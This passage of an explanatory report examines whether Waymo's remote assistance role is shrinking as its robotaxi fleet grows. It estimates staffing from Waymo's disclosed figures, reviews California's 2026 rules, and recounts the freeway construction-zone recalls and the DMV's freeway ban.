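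Markey promised a bill that would set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report, according to his office. Meanwhile, the House was considering the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would limit what states can require of automated vehicles. Smith warns that the act could stop states from requiring backup manual controls, which firefighters and police might need when remote staff cannot move a car. He opposes overriding state law before federal regulators have done more to regulate automated vehicles themselves, because it is the states that can order unsafe vehicles off the road.

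Limits on remote assistants' location and on delay would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, because the assistant was in an American office and the car was standing still. A reporting rule would not have prevented it either, but the reports could show how often assistants make mistakes like the "No" from Novi.

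## 2026: whether the remote role is shrinking as the fleet grows

A remote agent can only give a wrong answer when a car requests help, so fewer requests should mean fewer mistakes like the one in Austin. In its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that improvements to its automated driving system had "materially reduced the rate of [remote assistance] requests per mile over time". It expects this to continue and says its staffing levels "will change accordingly".

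The letter does not state the old rate, the new rate, the period over which the rate fell, or whether staffing will go up or down. Waymo writes that requests do not grow "in a 1-1 ratio" with miles, which means only that requests grow more slowly than miles. If miles grow fast enough, the company will still need more agents.

Elsewhere in the letter, Waymo treats remote assistance as a lasting part of its business. It says it "will maintain a mix" of local and foreign remote staff as it enters other countries, so that its service can run day and night. Waymo was answering a question about where the agents work, so this is not quite a promise to keep them permanently. But a company that expected to stop using remote assistance soon would have had little reason to plan where those staff would work. In its public summary of the same day, Waymo likewise described investing in an operations team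 to match its global scale. The letter does not promise to end the role or give a date by which the cars should operate without remote help.

### Three ways to measure the role

People who argue about whether the remote role is shrinking may have different quantities in mind. Requests per mile measure how often the cars ask for help. The number of cars per agent measures how much labour the service needs for its size. The total number of agents determines how many people have the job. All three can improve or worsen separately, and a simple formula connects them:

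agents on duty = miles driven per hour × requests per mile × hours spent on each request ÷ share of their time that agents are busy

Suppose the fleet's mileage grows fivefold while requests per mile fall by 60 per cent. If agents spend the same time on each request and are just as busy, Waymo would need 5 × 0.4 = 2 times as many of them. Each agent would cover two and a half times as many cars, so Waymo could truthfully say that its cars had become much more independent, even though it employed twice as many people to help them.

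Waymo would have to cut requests per mile by 80 per cent to keep the same number of agents through a fivefold expansion. With a smaller cut, it would have to hire more agents unless they worked faster or had less idle time.

### What 70 agents can do

Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports that Waymo had kept figures such as its 70 agents on duty confidential until the week of the letter. The newsletter describes the 70 people as overseeing the fleet, which could suggest that they watch it, but Waymo says they only answer requests.

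At the time, Waymo had about 3,000 cars, or 43 for each agent on duty. They drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. However, many of the cars were parked, charging or being cleaned at any moment. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drove an average of about 23,800 miles each hour. If a moving car averaged 15 mph, which is a guess, about 1,600 were moving at once, or 23 for each agent.

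Mileage is a better measure because it does not require guessing the average speed. Keeping 70 agents on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 agent-hours, so Waymo's cars drive about 340 miles and complete about 34 rides per agent-hour. If each agent worked 40 hours a week, Waymo would need almost 300 people to keep 70 on duty, before allowing for holidays, illness and training.

A safety driver, by comparison, works one hour for every 15 miles at the same average speed, so replacing safety drivers with remote agents cuts this labour by about 96 per cent. If either worker cost the company $40 an hour, a safety driver would add $2.67 to the cost of each mile and the remote agents about 12 cents. Removing the agents entirely would then save about $1.20 on a ten-mile trip. The $40 wage is hypothetical, and half of the agents work in the Philippines, where Waymo may pay much less.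 Even so, Waymo had a much stronger financial reason to remove the safety driver than it now has to remove the agents.

The count of 70 agents includes the Event Response Team but not the workers who answer riders' ordinary questions, the roadside crews who retrieve stranded cars, or the police officers and firefighters who sometimes move a car themselves. The number of agents could therefore fall without the cars needing fewer people. If remote staff gave up on difficult cases sooner and sent a crew, the count might fall while the total work increased.

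### From staff numbers to requests

Any estimate from these figures of how often a Waymo asks for help depends almost entirely on how long an agent takes over each request and how much of a shift an agent spends waiting for requests. Waymo says only that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Each row of the table below is consistent with 70 agents and 4 million miles a week.

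| Time spent on each request | Share of the shift spent answering | Answers per agent-hour | Miles driven per answer | Answers per ten-mile trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 80% | 288 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 60 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 seconds | 10% | 12 | 28 | 0.4 |

In the first row, a typical passenger's car gets help eight or nine times during the ride, while in the last row most rides could pass without any. These would be very different services, but the published figures are consistent with both.

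The table also counts only requests that an agent answers, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. If that means nine in ten, a car in the middle row sends a request about every half mile. Some of the 70 agents may be handling collisions or calls from the police, which would leave fewer people to answer the cars and lower the true request rate.

The staffing figure sets a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive, because 70 people can handle only a limited number of requests. It rules out a separate remote driver for each car. It does not show whether requests are rare or agents answer them quickly, and one count from one month cannot show a trend.

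### Why Waymo keeps the rate secret

Waymo has much better figures than these. It told Markey that it tracks requests for remote assistance by city and time of day, and compares them with forecasts of trips and mileage to decide how many agents to schedule. It refused to tell him how often these requests occur or what share of them change a car's driving plan.

Waymo gave two reasons for this that do not fit together very well. It first argued that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", because cars settle so many requests themselves. Later in the letter, it argued that disclosing the data would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress". If the number of requests reveals little about how well the ADS performs, a competitor should not learn much about Waymo's engineering from it. The two arguments are easier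 to reconcile if the raw total is uninformative but a breakdown by city and type of request is revealing, in which case Waymo could publish the total.

The company also listed "operator-to-vehicle ratios" among its confidential information. Yet the same letter gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet, so anyone can calculate an overall ratio. Waymo presumably wants to protect data on how the ratio varies, for example between a new city and an old one or between a quiet night and a busy evening. An outsider would need those figures to check whether the company has enough staff for a bad day.

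May Mobility gave Markey a different reason for withholding its rate. It said companies have no standard way to measure these sessions, so their numbers are not comparable and could mislead. The objection is fair, because one company might count every confirmation check while another counts only the times a car stops and cannot continue, and the more candid company would look worse. A regulator could fix this by defining what counts as a request and requiring every company to use that definition, as the CPUC did when it defined a stoppage event.

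Even with a standard definition, a low rate of requests would not necessarily be good. Waymo can reduce requests by improving its software or by programming the cars not to send them, as it did for many confirmation checks after the San Francisco blackout. An ADS that becomes overconfident will also send fewer requests. Readers would need the rate of mistakes as well as the rate of requests to tell these cases apart.

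### From 3,000 cars to 20,000

The fleet has grown by about half since Waymo published its agent count. Recall filings give the best figures for fleet size, because Waymo has to tell the federal regulator how many vehicles each recall affects.

| Date | Vehicles | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | The school bus recall |
| February 2026 | about 3,000 | The fleet, according to Waymo |
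| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars capable of driverless freeway trips |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Two recalls that appear to cover the whole fleet |

The last figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and includes cars with both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's ADS. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty for a fleet of that size, each would have 64 cars instead of 43. If it had hired agents in proportion to its fleet, it would have about 105 on duty.

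The number of areas Waymo serves has grown faster than its fleet. Waymo was operating in six major cities in February. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that by November it was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counted 13 operating areas in the same week, possibly because Waymo groups some neighbouring cities together. Fox News reported that the company was preparing for more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London.

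Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to an InsideEVs headline that accompanies Hogan's article on the November recalls. To reach that number, the fleet would have to more than quadruple in a little over 13 months. It would need to grow by almost 12 per cent a month, compared with less than 5 per cent a month between February and November. Waymo may well miss the date, but 20,000 cars is a useful fleet size for working out what would happen to the remote staff.

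The next table shows how many agents Waymo would need on duty for 20,000 cars. It assumes that the distance each car drives, the time agents spend on each request, and how busy agents are all stay the same as in February.

| Fall in requests per mile since February 2026 | Agents on duty | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 467 | 43 |
| 60% | 187 | 107 |
| 85% | 70 | 286 |
| 90% | 47 | 429 |

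The remote staff would shrink only if requests per mile fell by more than 85 per cent in under two years. That is possible, since Waymo says the rate of improvement so far has been significant, and a single software change can remove a whole category of requests. But "significant" could mean a fall of 30 per cent or 90 per cent. In most plausible outcomes, Waymo will have more agents at the end of 2027 than it had in February 2026, and each will cover many more cars.

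The table may overstate the hiring a little, because a large staff is somewhat more efficient than a small one. Requests arrive at random, so a company needs spare agents for busy moments. Call centres often set the number of spare agents in proportion to the square root of the average workload. If requests keep 35 agents busy on average and the company adds twice the square root of 35, it needs about 47 people. If the workload doubles to 70, it needs about 87, which is 1.85 times as many.

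This saving depends on the requests being unrelated, unlike those during the San Francisco blackout. If Waymo doubles its fleet in a city, a surge of that kind doubles too. Expanding into new cities strains the remote staff less, because agents who normally serve Phoenix and Miami can help when San Francisco loses power. A company can also run fewer cars when its staff cannot keep up. Zoox, in its own letter to Markey, said it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and will reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. Under a rule like that, remote staffing limits how many cars can run during a surge, even if they rarely request help at other times.

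### New cities bring new questions

Expansion can also raise the overall rate of requests, even while the rate falls in every city. Cars in new cities send more requests because they have not yet met most of the awkward junctions there, as cars have in cities Waymo has served for years. Suppose, with invented figures, that cars in established cities send 5 requests per 100 miles, cars in new cities send 15, and new cities account for 10 per cent of the driving. The average is 6 per 100 miles. A year later, both rates have fallen by a fifth, to 4 and 12, but new cities account for 40 per cent of the driving, so the average has risen to 7.2.

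Waymo says its rate has been falling, so this effect had not outweighed its improvements, at least up to February. It had launched in only a few cities by then. Adding London and Tokyo would be a larger step than adding Orlando, because traffic in London and Tokyo keeps to the left and the signs and road markings differ. The agents would also have to learn those rules.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they have no script for. Hogan thinks this is the hardest part of the problem, because driving involves social interaction as well as following rules. For example, an officer directing traffic suspends the ordinary rules and makes up new ones. Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer, or if a diversion leads it onto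 a road where it is not allowed to drive. Hogan still expects Waymo to solve such cases "recall by recall".

Remote assistance seems well suited to some of these questions. A person viewing the camera images can usually tell a police officer from a passer-by in a reflective jacket, and can plan a way round a forbidden road. If unusual situations are as varied as Hogan suggests, Waymo could halve the number of requests many times and still need people for some of them. The remaining requests would tend to be the hardest, so agents might answer fewer questions but take longer over each, which the staffing table does not account for. They would also get less practice at the easy ones.

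However, a person can only help if the car recognises that it has a problem, and one of the cases behind the November recalls suggests that it sometimes doesn't. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a Waymo that followed an officer's directions at a junction. Something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver would remember that the officer was there. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November. The better fix was probably in the ADS, because a car that has lost track of the officer would not request help.

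### What California requires

State rules also make it hard for Waymo to do without remote staff, though they require less than people often suppose. California used to ask a company deploying driverless cars to certify that each car had a communication link with "the remote operator, if any". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles replaced this wording in rules it announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

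The new text requires a link that lets the car "seek and receive remote operations support, as applicable", and that transmits the car's location and status. A passenger service must also have a way to talk to its riders if the car fails or cannot continue without a driver. The company must monitor both the car and the link continuously over a redundant network, and explain to the California DMV what the car will do if the connection fails.

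The rule requires that help can reach the car and that the company can explain which staff do what after a car stops. It does not require the ADS to ask a person anything, and the words "as applicable" seem to leave room for a car that never needs advice. Software can monitor a car's status and connection, so the requirement can be consistent with Waymo's statement that its agents do not continuously monitor the cars.

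The new rules also replace the old term "remote operator" with separate terms for a remote driver and a remote assistant. Either may ask the ADS to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, so in California, telling a car to stop does not by itself make someone a driver. Companies must send the department photographs of the equipment their remote staff use, such as keyboards, joysticks or steering wheels. Officials can use these photographs to help assess a company's claim that its staff only advise, although a person can do some of the driving with a keyboard.

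California's emergency rules are harder to meet without people. The 30-second limit on answering first responders comes from the California Legislature's *CA AB1777*. An amended version of that bill called for a two-way voice device in each car so that emergency workers nearby could speak to "a remote human operator".

Even if Waymo's cars never sent another assistance request, California law would still require the company to have people on duty day and night to answer the police and fire services. Their number would depend on how many emergencies the cars are involved in, and more on the busiest few minutes of the year than on the average day. Improvements in the ADS might reduce this work, but much more slowly than they reduce requests for help with things like traffic cones. This part of the remote role seems likely to last as long as the law does.

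### The first freeway recall gave remote staff more to do

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 are the clearest public case of the company expanding what its remote staff can do in response to a fault. On 11 April, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made some changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

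NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, gives two possible causes. The ADS either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, a car might detect a threat in its own lane and treat the gap between the cones as safer. New software improved the car's recognition of construction zones, changed its priorities and made it slow down if it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

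The company also made operational changes, some of them to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" if a car enters a freeway construction zone. It is unclear from the filing what the agents can now do that they could not do before. It might be a new kind of path proposal or permission to use an existing tool in more places. In either case, Waymo gave its agents a larger role in a dangerous situation four months after telling Markey that its cars needed them less and less. Both can be true, because cars may ask for help less often overall while the help becomes more important when they do, a change that the rate of requests per mile would not show.

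The added help is for getting a car out of a construction zone it has already entered. Agents can do little to keep it from entering, because a car that does not recognise the closure will not request help, and at freeway speed it would pass the cones before an answer arrived. Another operational change was meant to identify planned construction zones in advance. If people enter these closures into the system before the cars set out, they are helping the cars without receiving a request. Waymo does not say who does this work, but such work could grow as requests decline.

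### Off the freeways again in November

The remedy did not work. Rivers reports that the November recall documents list eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The following day, police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. A Waymo tried to pass them and drove briefly onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, and a video of the encounter spread widely. Hogan had been puzzled by the first traffic break he encountered, but he had stayed behind the patrol cars because the officers obviously did not want to race.

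On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department blamed "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrections. The order covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

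Waymo filed the two recalls two days later. It told Reuters that the closed-lane incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It was still working on a permanent remedy, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But the first freeway recall describes 13 cars entering construction zones, and the second lists 11 incidents in six weeks, after Waymo had installed the fix. The fix clearly did not solve the problem, but it is impossible to say whether it reduced the rate of incidents without knowing the number of freeway miles.

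Potter does not list remote staff among the DMV's reasons for its order, and Claims Journal does not mention them in its account of the recalls. This fits the most likely explanation, that the cars did not ask for help before driving into the closed lanes. But it does not show whether agents helped any of the 11 cars get out, using the capability Waymo had added in June, or how well that worked.

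The withdrawal from freeways will also make Waymo's request figures harder to interpret. A freeway mile probably produces fewer requests than a city mile. If so, requests per mile will have risen in November even though the software did not get worse, and will fall again when freeway trips return. Anyone comparing the two periods would need separate rates for freeways and city streets.

Before it lifts the order, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the freeway. It has not said how long this might take. Meanwhile, Waymo continues to test its cars on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.
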